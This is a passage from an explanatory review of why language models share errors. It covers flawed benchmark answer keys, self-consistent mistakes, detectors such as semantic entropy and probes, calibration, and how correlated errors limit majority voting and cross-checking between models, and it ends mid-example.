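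Wrong answer keys could explain more of the 60% agreement on HELM. If 3% of MMLU's keys were wrong, two independent models with true error rates of about 15% would reach 60% agreement. If 6.5% were wrong, true error rates of about 19% would be enough. But wrong keys can't explain most of the agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which almost always gave the same wrong answer. Both missed about 22% of all the questions, more than three times the estimated share of flawed questions.

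The finding that more accurate models share more errors is less secure. Kim and colleagues' estimate of the effect of accuracy was much larger on HELM than on Hugging Face. Wrong answer keys could explain this if they mattered more on HELM, the easier test, but the tests also differ in other ways, such as the number of options and the models tested. Nobody seems to have recalculated either study's correlations on corrected questions.

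### Telling a wrong key from a shared misconception

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, examined the questions on which models agree in this way. They gave 12 models from six developers 3,076 medical questions. All 12 models got the same 107 questions wrong, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

One question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The answer in the answer key is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". Like others of its type, the question is about a particular study's conclusion, so a reasonable answer can differ from the key.

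Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys. It flagged 65 of the 107 questions that every model missed and none of a set of 60 that every model got right. Of the 65, it classified 18 as having a wrong key, one as having an outdated key, and 46 as being ambiguous or having another acceptable answer.

The audit found fault with 59 of the 94 questions on which most models agreed. The other 35 look like real shared mistakes. But the auditor is also a language model, so if it had learned the same misconception as the others, it would have marked a correct answer key as wrong. No clinician checked its verdicts on the keys.

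A statistical method has the same weakness. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. For each question, they compared how well two curves fit the answers, one in which stronger models are more likely to match the answer key and one in which they are less likely. If the second curve fits better, the key is suspect.

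GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabelled, after weighing the judgements of several strong models. But a misconception that became more common as models improved would produce the same curve as a wrong label. Neither the curve nor a panel of models can reliably distinguish between the two.

People can break this circle by checking the answers against other sources. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' answers to flag 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks for human review. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Such flaws can badly distort a strong model's results. According to Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, have errors, and correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second in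 the ranking.

Given these reviews, wrong answer keys are a serious possible explanation for why the best models agree on easy tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that mislabelling and bad questions had caused most of the recorded errors on most of the benchmarks it cleaned. Nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every cleaned benchmark, but there were often few left to check for overlap.

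### Options that tempt every model

Even when the answer key has no errors, a multiple-choice test gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, usually including one that looks right. Suppose that two models, whenever they err, choose the most tempting of three wrong options 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will give the same wrong answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both miss, which is almost exactly the HELM average.

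When two models pick the same wrong option on a multiple-choice test, their agreement is real in the sense that both made the same mistake. But the test writer supplied that option, and perhaps neither model would have given that answer to an open-ended question.

Models may also prefer certain positions, such as option A, when they guess. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which keeps its preferences but breaks any link between models. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models missed, and its result was not statistically significant. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a preference for certain answer letters across 24 models, but the result depended on one very small model,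 Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference therefore seems unlikely to explain agreement among strong models.

Removing the answer options makes the same questions much harder. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% on the three sets of questions they asked both ways. Chen found that the share of hard science questions that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. Neither result shows how often the models made the same mistake when they answered without options.

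### Why one study found 60% and another 9.6%

Tan and colleagues compared free answers, and their figure is far lower than Kim and colleagues'. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The two studies measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that most of the overlap disappears without multiple-choice options.

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models missed, while Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen was consistently wrong, including those that Llama answered correctly. Llama is the larger model, so there were probably many of those. Tan and colleagues also required Llama to repeat its wrong answer in all 16 attempts, whereas Kim and colleagues needed only one answer from each model.

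The two measures can give very different figures for the same pair of models. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model gets 40 of those questions wrong on its first attempt. If it gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 24 of the 40, the overlap is 60% by Kim and colleagues' measure. If it repeats that answer in every attempt on only 10 of the 100 questions, the overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure.

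The rate of matches expected by chance also differs. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time, while random free answers would almost never match, so 9.6% could be far above chance. The 9.6% figure also comes from just one pair of models.

Models' errors still overlap somewhat in other tests where they write their own answers. The five coding models in Churilov's study invented some of the same package names, and whether a package exists doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion. But most of the invented names weren't common to all five, so the 60% from multiple-choice tests is a poor guide to how often models will agree on a false answer in ordinary use.

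### Questions that are hard for everyone

Two models can also miss the same questions just because some are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 55% error rate. Each model gets 30% wrong overall. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both models would be wrong on 9% of questions and CAPA would be zero. If their errors are independent only among questions of the same difficulty, both are wrong on about 15% and CAPA is 0.17.

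In this example, two models that are both wrong still choose the same wrong option 33% of the time, because difficulty affects whether a model errs but not which wrong option it chooses. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain Kim and colleagues' figures, unless the wrong options on harder questions are also more tempting.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained the trend they found. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly and calculated average similarity at each level of difficulty. Similarity was nearly constant, rising slightly for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause.

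The check is useful but indirect, because it averages over models of all abilities. It shows how similarity changes with difficulty, but doesn't directly show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among equally hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found that much of the excess correlation disappears after accounting for difficulty, but it addressed a different question, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

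For someone who wants to poll several models, errors that come from difficulty are still real, because the models fail together whatever the reason.

### Forecasts have no answer key

Forecasting seems to avoid these problems, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, from May 2026, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave one probability per question. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

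The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The study cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, since the questions dated back as far as 2019, but leaving out 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right raised the average only slightly, to 0.78.

Each forecaster's error on a question is their forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for everyone. If an event happens, forecasts of 60% and 80% have errors of −0.4 and −0.2. If it doesn't happen, the errors are +0.6 and +0.8. Because no forecast can be above 1 or below 0, two forecasters can never err in opposite directions on the same question. It is therefore unsurprising that the models' errors had the same direction.

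Suppose that half of all events happen. Two forecasters give an average probability of 65% to events that happen and 35% to those that don't, and their forecasts vary around these averages independently, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The outcome pushes both errors 0.35 in the same direction, which adds 0.35² = 0.1225 to the variance of each. The independent variation adds 0.22², or about 0.048. The correlation between their errors is

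0.1225 / (0.1225 + 0.048) ≈ 0.72.

These imaginary forecasters have an average squared error of 0.17, close to the models' 0.16–0.18. A correlation near 0.77 can therefore arise even when forecasters share little or no error beyond what the shared outcome produces. Two forecasters who knew nothing, and whose forecasts varied just as much around 50%, would have an even higher correlation of 0.84.

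The human range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, not from people answering these 568 questions. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual Metaculus forecasters. Researchers could also correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, in which case the imaginary forecasters above would score zero. Even this wouldn't isolate shared mistakes, since two good forecasters who read the same news will often give similar probabilities.

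The study's other results are better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the formula doesn't force that. They overestimated most on technology questions, by about 25 points on average. Human forecasters had overestimated these by the same amount before ChatGPT launched. This would make sense if the models had learned some of this bias from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics and 24 technology questions.

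### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use difficult factual questions, because strong models make too few errors on easy ones. Human experts would first check the reference answers against original sources. The researchers would then ask each model every question several times, both with and without answer options. They would include models of several sizes from each of several developers, and ideally a group of people as well.

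Researchers would then compare how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer with how often independent models would do so on equally difficult questions. If errors in the answer keys had produced the trend, agreement would no longer rise with accuracy once the keys were corrected. If the multiple-choice options had produced it, agreement would rise with accuracy in the multiple-choice version but not when models wrote their own answers. If agreement still rose with accuracy after both changes, that would be strong evidence that better models share more mistakes. Comparing models of different sizes within each family would also show whether making a model larger leads it to share more mistakes.

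Part of this can be tested without collecting new model answers. Experts have relabelled a sample of MMLU, and HELM has published dozens of models' answers to the original questions. Recalculating Kim and colleagues' figures with the corrected answer keys, and without the ambiguous questions, would show how much of the HELM trend remains.

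## Does a larger model repeat its mistakes, and can it detect them?

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model again. This exposes mistakes that change between attempts, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. If larger models make more of these repeated mistakes, a consistent answer is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

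### Voting and semantic entropy

Language models normally pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a user samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. With 15 samples, majority voting picks the right answer more than 80% of the time. But if the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, it picks the right answer only 21% of the time, which is worse than the 40% from asking once.

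Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Bahuguna on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another.

Semantic entropy, the warning sign that Chakrabarti tested, uses the same samples. Software groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one answer. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

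*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

added up over all the groups. Say a model gives a town's founding year ten times. If six answers agree on one year, three on another and the last is different, *H* is 0.90. Ten different years give 2.30, and ten identical ones give zero, whether the year is right or wrong. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, put the problem generally: detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness.

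### Counting repeated errors

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). They used questions from SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

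This is the most direct evidence that making a model larger doesn't remove its repeated mistakes. But it doesn't show that a consistent answer from a larger model deserves less trust, because larger models also give more right answers consistently. Suppose a small model answers 300 of 1,000 questions the same way every time and gets 30 of those wrong, while a large one answers 800 the same way every time and gets 32 wrong. The large model makes slightly more self-consistent errors, but the chance that a consistent answer is wrong falls from 10% to 4%. Someone who has seen 16 identical answers needs to know that chance, but Tan and colleagues report only the number of errors.

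Wrong reference answers could also keep the count of self-consistent errors from falling, because the grader would mark a model wrong for consistently giving the true answer. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic grader disagreed with human graders on only one of 300 answers, but that check doesn't measure how many reference answers were wrong.

The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If a one-token answer has an 80% probability and its only rival has 20%, these become about 94% and 6%. The chance of getting the first answer 15 times in a row rises from about 4% at a temperature of 1 to about 40% at 0.5. Some "self-consistent" errors would therefore vary at a higher temperature. As expected, *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty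 hallucinations in Mistral models at 0.5 than at 1.

Rewording a question may expose other mistakes. Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, whereas Ganesh and Shokri looked at consistency across prompts and found over 50% inconsistency on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT.

### Why a larger model might settle on a wrong answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at how a model starts its answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% probability to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", all of which could begin an accepted name, and 31% to "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. A model that always takes the most likely token gets this question wrong, even though the tokens that could begin an accepted name total 49%.

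That kind of split was typical of small models. In large models with instruction tuning, the right answer usually had one dominant spelling, and a wrong answer had a higher probability. In errors where the right answer had a probability of at least 20% but the model began with a different one, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Size alone therefore didn't raise the probability of the wrong first token, though the comparison is slightly imperfect because the largest Qwen model was from an older generation than the rest.

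The paper reports that the right answer had substantial probability in 16–47% of the tuned models' hallucinations, and that this share rose with model size. These figures probably overstate how often the models had the answer. In about 80% of these cases, the first token was correct and the model then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote Adam Levine. The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was predicting Adam Levine. The stricter cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 3% of hallucinations in the smallest tuned models and 6–10% in the largest.

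Even a probability of 0.57 is too low to explain most self-consistent errors. At the temperature Tan and colleagues used, it would rise to roughly 0.73, and the model would then produce the same first token 15 times in a row less than 1% of the time. Greater decisiveness can produce repeated errors only where the probability is well above this average.

### Errors on harder problems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger and more capable models are often less consistent in their failures. They split a model's error into two parts:

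error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 100% if variance makes up nearly all of the error.

The table shows how this works for a multiple-choice question where a model chooses either the right option or one particular wrong option. It uses squared distances, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. A wrong choice has an error of 2, one point for the option the model should have chosen and one for the option it chose.

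| Right answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so it rises as a model improves. If a model used to miss a question every time and now gets it right in four attempts out of ten, its error-incoherence has risen from 0 to 0.4.

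To test the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and reasoning switched on. They sorted MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them, and took at least 30 samples per question. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

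The arithmetic above may explain both trends. Once a model reliably answers an easy question correctly, it stops making errors on that question, so a growing share of the remaining errors on easy questions comes from those it always misses. On hard questions, a larger model more often goes from never being right to sometimes being right.

The results for longer reasoning are stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all made less consistent errors on questions they reasoned about for longer, and the same happened on coding tasks that took more steps. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues tested this by dividing the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both. Instructing models to reason for longer, however,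 slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

They also averaged groups of answers from o4-mini. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth but does not change the bias.

### Turning reasoning on

Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning more directly, by giving the same problems to Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The parameters are identical in both modes, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. Each model answered each problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers to a problem were the same. For example, if a model's five wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 30%.

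| Chance that two wrong answers match | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14% | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 16% | 25% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 61% | 77% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 59% | 75% | 77% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. The models missed fewer problems with reasoning on, so the wrong answers came from a different set. But the pattern held in all nine comparisons that could be limited to problems missed at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it.

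Size had no such effect. The larger model's wrong answers matched each other less often than the smaller model's on all five tests with reasoning off, and on three with reasoning on. The large jump on AMC means little, because the 32B model gave at least two wrong answers in both modes on only seven of its problems.

Switching reasoning on can make errors more alike, even though longer reasoning makes them more varied. A model that has to answer a mathematics problem at once may produce almost any number, whereas one that works through it will more often make the same mistake. Among worked solutions, the longer ones have more steps at which two attempts can diverge.

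The extra repetition matters less for voting than one might expect, because a reasoning model has fewer errors to correct. The models were right in fewer than half their attempts on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### How the results fit together

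Tan and colleagues count errors, while Hägele and colleagues measure shares of error. If a small model makes 60 errors, ten of them self-consistent, and a larger one makes 30, again with ten self-consistent, the number of self-consistent errors stays the same but their share doubles from 17% to 33%. That increase is in the same direction as Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions, so the two studies disagree only about the hardest questions, where the trend is noisy.

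The consistent part of the error shrank with size in the Qwen3 models, but the number of self-consistent errors did not shrink in Tan and colleagues' models. Different tasks probably explain much of this difference. Tan and colleagues asked for short facts, and a model that has learned a wrong fact can't usually correct it by thinking longer, while a model that reasons through a problem has some chance of noticing a bad step. Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next, which would make some errors less consistent than they would be with a fixed prompt.

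So a larger model is less likely to be wrong when asked for a fact, but when it is wrong, asking again is less likely to reveal the mistake. Asking again is still worthwhile for a long piece of reasoning.

### Detecting errors that repeat

Researchers usually score error detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

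Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One used the average probability of the answer's tokens, another asked the model whether its own answer was true, and a third used semantic entropy. The team also trained probes on the models' internal activations. The ranges below cover all four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
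|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the best detectors to about chance on self-consistent errors. This was inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy is close to zero by definition. If 92% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.46, which is what they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that they fail, and they all did worse on self-consistent errors too.

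The last row shows the benefit of a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe scores the second model's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from the probe on the first model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. The probe on Llama alone scored 0.874, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little, even though their own probes did slightly worse than the original one, so their activations must contain some information that the first model's do not.

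### Whether larger models are better judges of their own answers

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and found that calibration improved with size in almost every case. They also had models answer open questions and then estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Answers rated above 50% were right more often than answers overall, and the gap widened with model size.

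Those were pre-trained models. When Kadavath and colleagues tested versions tuned on human feedback, the calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this to repeated sampling in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated at every size, including those with under a billion parameters, and more capable ones were no better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training penalises a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time but is right on only 60% of such questions, lowering the probability of that answer would improve its predictions,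 and training should make such an easy improvement.

Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, training on example answers hurt calibration only slightly, but further training on preferences between answers made it much worse.

If a model is calibrated in this sense, an answer that appears in all 50 samples should almost always be right, so self-consistent errors should be rare. The models in Tan and colleagues' study were all instruction-tuned, so post-training may have caused many of the errors that remained at larger scale. Yeom and colleagues' comparison of tuned and untuned models also suggests this. A simple test would be to repeat Tan and colleagues' count on the pre-trained versions of the same models.

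Among tuned models, calibration can improve with size merely because larger models are right more often. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, and larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy came closer to that level. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed the effect of accuracy by using only questions on which three models gave the same answer. On those questions, the larger models' confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only three models spanning about 6 billion parameters.

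Good calibration also isn't enough to catch errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same score. In a similar case, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training on human preferences slightly improved the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B but lowered its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.50.

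### What probes can detect

A model's activations may contain information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (August 2026) reports the clearest improvement in error detection with model size. Its probes scored 0.86–0.91 in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and about 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B.

Researchers feed a model many true and false answers, record its activations, and average them separately for each kind. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations, and an answer's position along it indicates whether the answer is false. That direction alone detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.83 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations reduced detection to chance. The highest-scoring probes also used the rest of the activations and combined several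 layers.

However, the datasets supplied both the true and the false answers, so the result shows that larger models distinguish them more clearly when reading text they didn't write. A false statement that a model would never make is presumably easier for it to recognise than one it makes every time. In a small check on 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself, the direction learned from supplied answers scored 0.477, slightly below chance.

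That check doesn't rule out detecting a model's own errors with a probe, because the researchers reused the old direction instead of training a new probe. Tan and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers and reached 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors. But their results give little reason to expect larger models' errors to be easier to detect. In their only comparison within a family, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B scored lower than the one on Qwen2.5 7B, with 0.75 against 0.83 on SciQ and 0.85 against 0.86 on TriviaQA.

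## What voting and cross-checking between models can achieve

When a model repeats a mistake, another model may still catch it. Several models can vote, or one can check another's answers, and both methods work much better if the models' errors are independent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 68% of the time, the majority is right 76% of the time with three voters, 87% with nine and 97% with 25. But if each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, as it can with repeated answers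 from one model.

A model's average accuracy can conceal that voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose nine models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 600 ordinary questions, each model is right 95% of the time. On the other 400, a common misconception favors the wrong answer, and each model is right only 30% of the time. One model alone gets 690 right. A majority vote gets nearly all of the 600 right but only about 40 of the 400, so its total is about 640. With more models, the total falls towards 600.

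The models in this example err independently on questions of the same kind, but the correlation between two models' errors across the whole test is about 0.47 because they all do badly on the same 400 questions.

The effective number of votes measures how much information such correlation removes. The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. If *k* votes each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation φ, their average has variance

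σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Even 100 such judges would provide only as much information as about 2.5 independent votes.

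The number of effective votes describes how much the average vote varies, but not how often the majority is right. The nine models in the example above have about 1.9 effective votes, yet their majority does worse than any one of them alone.

### A panel of nine models

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, two sets of 1,000 items, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained an event. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three sets, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label. The fourth test, RewardBench, has fixed answers, and models pick the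 better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

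The vote clearly lost to the best single model on three of the four sets and tied with it on MNLI. But Kohli identified the best model from its results on the same items, and someone starting a new task would have to guess which model was best.

Some correlation is inevitable because some items are harder than others. To see how much this mattered, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and simulated judges that erred independently within each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. The questions that are hard for models can be quite different from those that are hard for people, as in the Polish medical exams, so a measure based on what is hard for models might explain more.

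Kohli also estimated that ten human labels carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, around twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the annotators' majority answer was treated as correct, so most annotators could never be counted as making the same mistake on an item, while most models could. Many of the models' "errors" on MNLI may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But ambiguity can't fully explain why the models had so few effective votes, since they had even fewer on RewardBench.

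Voting added little accuracy, but the majority label was more likely to be right when all the models agreed. All nine gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 91% of those labels were right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Independent judges as accurate as these models would almost never all agree on a wrong label, so a user who relied on Condorcet's theorem would trust a unanimous panel far too much.

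Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Using models from different companies was also less useful than one might expect, because each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies.

### One model checking another

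Voting needs at least three models, but a user with two can still accept a claim only if both accept it. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often this fails. If the models accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) × √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

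of the false claims. The product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from correlation.

Consider a weaker pair of models with a low correlation and a stronger pair with a high one.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 30% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.0% | 1.0% |
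| Overlap from correlation | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| False claims that both accept | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | 44% | 55% |

Out of 1,000 false claims, 132 get past the weaker pair of models and 55 get past the stronger pair. The stronger pair is safer, but its second model catches a smaller share of the first model's errors, 45 of 100 (45%) compared with 168 of 300 (56%) in the weaker pair.

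When both models have the same error rate *p*, the share of errors that goes unexposed is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which approaches ρ as errors become rare. For very accurate models, correlation therefore largely determines how many of one model's errors a second model will expose, so evidence that correlation rises with capability matters. But correlation would have to rise a great deal to make a stronger pair worse overall. Even with a correlation of 1, two models with 10% error rates would both accept only 10% of false claims, compared with 13.2% for the weaker pair.

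Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a checker from another family helps. Among 15 open models from five families, the average correlation was lower across families than within them (0.26 versus 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). When they fitted the probes differently, correlation was again lower across families (0.35 versus 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

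Two families had only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, so they made those pairs look worse. After Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, cross-family pairs had one percentage point less false agreement than same-family pairs with one kind of probe and no less with the other. The benefit was small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and correlation was only modestly lower in cross-family pairs. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

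These family comparisons use probes that read the models' internal activity, so they may not hold for written answers. Still, they suggest that someone choosing a checker should measure its accuracy rather than assume that a model from a different family will catch more errors.

Cross-checking can catch more errors if the user also asks both models about the opposite claim. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and the user can see this without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. In the other cases, at least one model was consistent but wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

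### Questions that every model misses

Besides taking a majority vote, a system can use a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, or a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. All three methods return an answer that one of the models gave. Chen points out that none of them can therefore be right on a question that every model gets wrong, so their accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads several drafts and writes a new answer, which could be right even if every draft was wrong.

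Correlations between the errors of pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions, and their errors follow one of two patterns.

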